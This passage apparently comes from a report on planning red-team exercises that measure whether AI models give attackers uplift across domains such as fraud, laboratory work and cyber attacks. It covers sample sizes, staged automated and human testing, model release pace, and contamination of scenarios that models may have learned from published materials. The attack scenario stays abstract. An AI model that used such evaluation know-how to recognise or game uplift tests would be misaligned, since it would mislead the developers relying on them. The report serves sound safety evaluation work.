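The required sample size depends heavily on the expected success rates. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial for rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which required about 75 people per arm. The actual rates were about 6%, so the trial was too small. If the red teams' true rates were 5% and 15%, half of what organisers expected, the exercise would need 141 teams per arm. A small pilot can show that the expected rates are too high before organisers book hundreds of specialists.

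Organisers also need reserve participants. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. A two-day exercise should lose fewer people, but if each specialist has a 5% chance of dropping out, about 19% of four-person teams will lose at least one member.

### Designs that need fewer people

| Design | Teams | Person-days | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
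| Separate arms, 10% against 30% | 62 per arm | 992 | The expected rates are right |
| Test only for a benefit from AI | 49 per arm | 784 | Nobody needs to know whether AI makes attackers worse |
| Larger expected effect, 10% against 50% | 20 per arm | 320 | AI helps twice as much as first expected |
| Crossover, two attempts per team | 45 in total | 720 | Teams learn nothing lasting from their first attempt |
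| One handoff, 25% against 58% | 34 pairs per arm | 68 | The tested handoff is the one that matters |

Of the designs with complete runs, planning for a larger effect saves the most time, but the exercise would probably miss a smaller one. If AI raised success from 10% to 30%, an exercise with 20 teams per arm would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. Organisers should choose this design only if a smaller effect would not change any decision.

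The crossover figure assumes that 8% of teams would succeed both times, 22% only with AI and 2% only without it. If a team's two results were unrelated, organisers would need 65 teams and 1,040 specialist-days, slightly more than with separate arms, but they would recruit 260 people instead of 496. A crossover therefore helps in either case when specialists are hard to find, but it saves specialist-days only if the same teams tend to do well in both attempts. It also needs two scenarios of similar difficulty.

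Testing one handoff is by far the cheapest option. The figure in the table assumes a coordinator and a laboratory specialist spend half a day turning a saved folder into a timetable. The rates come from the invented results for coordinators with and without AI. This design cannot show whether the complete attack works, so organisers need other evidence to justify choosing that handoff.

### Scarce specialists and used-up scenarios

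Organisers could fill the 496 places with a pool of 40 specialists, ten from each domain. Each would take part 12 or 13 times and give up about 25 working days. Few employers will release a money-laundering investigator for that long, and specialists may have to leave at short notice in a crisis. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) reports that the headquarters originally chosen for Millennium Challenge was serving in Afghanistan when the exercise began. Its replacement had two weeks to prepare.

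The staff who run exercises are scarce too. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that the department could not sustain TOPOFF without its contractor, which held much of the expertise. An AI developer that hires a new contractor for every exercise will lose such expertise each time. A small permanent team could keep the scenarios, scoring rules and records, and bring in specialists when needed.

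Specialists who take part more than once need a new scenario each time. A laboratory specialist who has already seen the stolen folder knows that its schedule is out of date, so the pool of 40 would need 13 different companies. Writing these scenarios would be a lot of work, since the one for TOPOFF 2 alone ran to 200 pages. They would have to differ in more than the company's name. In one version the schedule might be wrong, while in another the schedule is correct but a machine has broken down.

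Even partial knowledge of the scenario beforehand can spoil an exercise. CIDRAP News cites a report that the people playing the president and his staff in TOPOFF 2 had made some of their decisions in advance. AI systems can also learn a scenario if a developer trains them on published materials or old logs.

To detect this, organisers can keep a few companies secret and unchanged, and write new ones for each exercise. Suppose a new model succeeds in 24 of 40 runs with the old companies and 14 of 40 with the new ones. The gap is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 4 to 46. Organisers should then test an older model that could not have seen either set. If the older model does equally well on both, the newer model has probably learned something about the old companies, and they are no longer suitable for comparing models.

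### Planning time and new models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, about one a month. The list is incomplete, so the real pace was faster. If organisers chose a model and then spent a year planning the exercise, as with Cyber Shield, at least a dozen newer models could be available by the first day.

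Claude Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at "The Last Ones", but Mythos Preview, announced only two months later, completed it. Test designers also have trouble keeping up with models, which solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI had predicted.

Human trials are even slower. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces the novice laboratory trial to early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial ran that summer, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had released at least five newer models.

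Participants received two models that came out during the 39-day trial, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the results describe a changing set of models. Using the same models throughout would have made the results easier to interpret but more out of date. For a short exercise, organisers should choose the model as late as possible and then keep it fixed. They can prepare the companies, rubrics and venue before choosing the model.

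Results for an old model are still useful for assessing a more capable successor. If the old model helped attackers complete a handoff, the successor probably can too, unless its safeguards prevent it. A finding that the old model gave no help is much weaker evidence about the successor, so developers should give such findings an expiry date.

### A staged programme

Organisers can keep costs down by using cheap methods to decide where to use expensive ones:

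| Step | Size | Cost | When to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion games | 10 two-hour games with 14 people each | 35 player-days | Experts expect a large uplift at a handoff, or disagree about it |
| Automated runs | 40 runs at each of 5 handoffs | About $34,000 to $80,000 of computing | A model succeeds at least once |
| Human tests | 2 handoffs | 136 person-days | AI clearly improves people's results |
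| End-to-end exercise | 62 teams per arm | 992 specialist-days | A decision depends on the result |

The lower computing estimate uses GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 per run. The higher one assumes $400 per run, because Bowley reports that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. Both prices are for complete cyber attacks, so runs at a single handoff should be cheaper. Neither includes the cost of building the test environment, which may be far higher than the cost of the runs.

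The automated step should be lenient because it decides what people will test. If a model has a 10% chance of success at a handoff, 40 runs have a 98.5% chance of including at least one success. Organisers should not save money by cutting runs short, because AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

A model that fails alone may still help a person who can correct its mistakes, so at least one of the human tests should cover a handoff that the models failed. If AI made no difference in that test, organisers could have more confidence in the automated screening.

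Evaluators should decide in advance what will make them repeat a test. Good triggers include a new model that does much better at a handoff, a change to a model's tools or safeguards, and a real attack that uses the same link between domains as the test. A fall in computing prices could also be a trigger, because attackers could then afford longer runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models usually gain more from large compute budgets, so repeating last year's test with last year's compute limit could miss much of the improvement.

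Frequent screening will produce some false alarms. Testing 12 models a year at five handoffs means 60 comparisons, and at the 5% level about three would show an improvement by chance. Organisers should repeat the automated runs before calling in specialists. If the improvement remains, they can repeat the human test of that handoff, and hold another end-to-end exercise only if its result could change a decision.

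### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Seattle Weekly argued that TOPOFF 2 spent heavily on improbable attacks and gave politicians a visible way to show they were doing something. It also wrote that the exercises cost more than the government spent each year researching the spread and treatment of diseases such as plague. A multi-domain AI exercise is open to the same criticism, because attackers usually have simpler ways to do harm.

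Spending on a single domain also has a more certain benefit. If better fraud controls halve the four-stage group's chance of raising money, they roughly halve its chance of completing the plan, however good its AI is at handoffs. The same controls also stop ordinary fraud. Some defensive work may even be cheap to automate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that AI agents' success at attacking keeps rising as they spend more, while the strongest models get close to their best defensive results within about 20 uses of a software tool.

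These are good reasons to pay for basic defences and single-domain tests first, but those tests can miss important changes. In the running example, the red team completed 12.5% of its attacks and lost about half of its expected successes at the laboratory handoff. An AI system that removed this loss would raise the completion rate to about 25% without improving any single-domain score. The developer might then spend money on better virology filters when the model had mainly helped by turning stolen files into timetables.

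An exercise that takes a tenth of a safety budget has to make the remaining money about 11% more effective to pay for itself. The early steps of the staged programme can plausibly do this, because they are cheap and help developers choose which safeguards to build. The full human exercise is harder to justify, so organisers should hold it only if a named person has said which decision it will inform, such as whether to release a model, and what result would change that decision. Otherwise the money should go to defences, as critics argue.
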